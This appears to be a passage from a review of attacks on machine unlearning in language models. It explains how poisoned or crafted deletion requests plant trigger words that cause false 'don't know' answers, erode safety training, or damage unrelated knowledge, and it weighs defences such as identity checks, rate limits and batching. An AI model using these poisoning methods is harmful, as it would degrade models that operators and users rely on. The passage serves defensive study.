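Ren and colleagues designed an attack on language models that needs no access to the weights. The attacker takes a normal forget set and rewrites some of its entries with a template that adds common words such as "please" and "then". The model learns to treat these words as signals to respond as if it didn't know the answer, and it then fails when users include them in ordinary prompts.

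Ren and colleagues defend against their attack by adding a third term to the unlearning loss. The term trains the model to answer ordinary questions in prompts that also contain a forgotten topic. They report that this makes the model much more robust to the attack.

Attackers can also craft deletion requests with narrower aims. *Refusal Is Not an Option*, by Song, Kim and colleagues, shows that such requests can weaken a model's safety training, as harmful fine-tuning data can. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses them to change both a model's answer and the reasoning that leads to it.

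### Checking and limiting requests

An operator could check the identity of anyone who requests a deletion. Article 12 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about someone's identity. These checks would make it harder to flood the service with requests from fake accounts or to delete someone else's data. They wouldn't stop the attacker Huang and colleagues describe, who may be a real person with real images in the training data.

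Checking the content of requests is more direct but difficult. Huang and colleagues tried six ways to verify requests against an attacker who made only slight changes to real training images. None filtered out the malicious requests without also blocking many honest ones. Requiring an exact match with the stored training data would probably catch altered images, but it would also reject an honest request if the person's copy had a different size or format.

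*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) instead stops the user from writing the forget set. The user gives only a minimal description of what to remove, such as a name, and the operator works out what the model knows about it. An attacker then can't insert extra words or altered examples, but can still choose the subject. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that damages the model's knowledge of something no request mentions. The attack uses only legitimate requests, so even a perfect check of each one would not prevent it.

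Rate limits would help against a burst of deletion requests. Article 12 also lets a company refuse or charge for clearly excessive requests, particularly repetitive ones. But many people can each send one request, and a single carefully crafted request may do all the damage.

Operators can reduce the number of updates by batching requests. *ICCU* (2026) argues that updating a model after each request is impractical anyway, and that operators should process requests in periodic rounds. The law allows this to some extent, since a company normally has a month to respond. *SoK* discusses another option, in which the operator goes back to the original model each time and removes everything requested so far. That avoids the damage from repeated updates, but the operator has to keep the data that people asked it to delete. FIT's filter has a similar problem, because it compares each new request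 with a stored history of old ones.

Batching also lets the operator test the model before releasing it and restore the saved version if it fails. But restoring that version would also undo the honest deletions in the batch, and the operator would have to find the harmful request before trying again. The attacker might thus block the deletion service without damaging the model that people use.

### Whether operators change the weights at all

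All these attacks require an operator that responds to deletion requests by changing the model's weights, and the studies don't establish how many operators do this. In 2024, Huang and colleagues still described wider deployment as a future possibility. *SoK* notes that most experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, much smaller than many commercial ones, and that larger models bring new cost and design problems.

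An operator can also handle deletion requests without changing the model's weights. Xu and colleagues describe a system, CURaTE, that keeps a record of deletion requests, detects questions related to them and declines to answer. The information stays in the model, so this may not satisfy someone who wants it erased. A malicious request could still make the system refuse ordinary questions, but the operator could fix that by removing one entry from the record.
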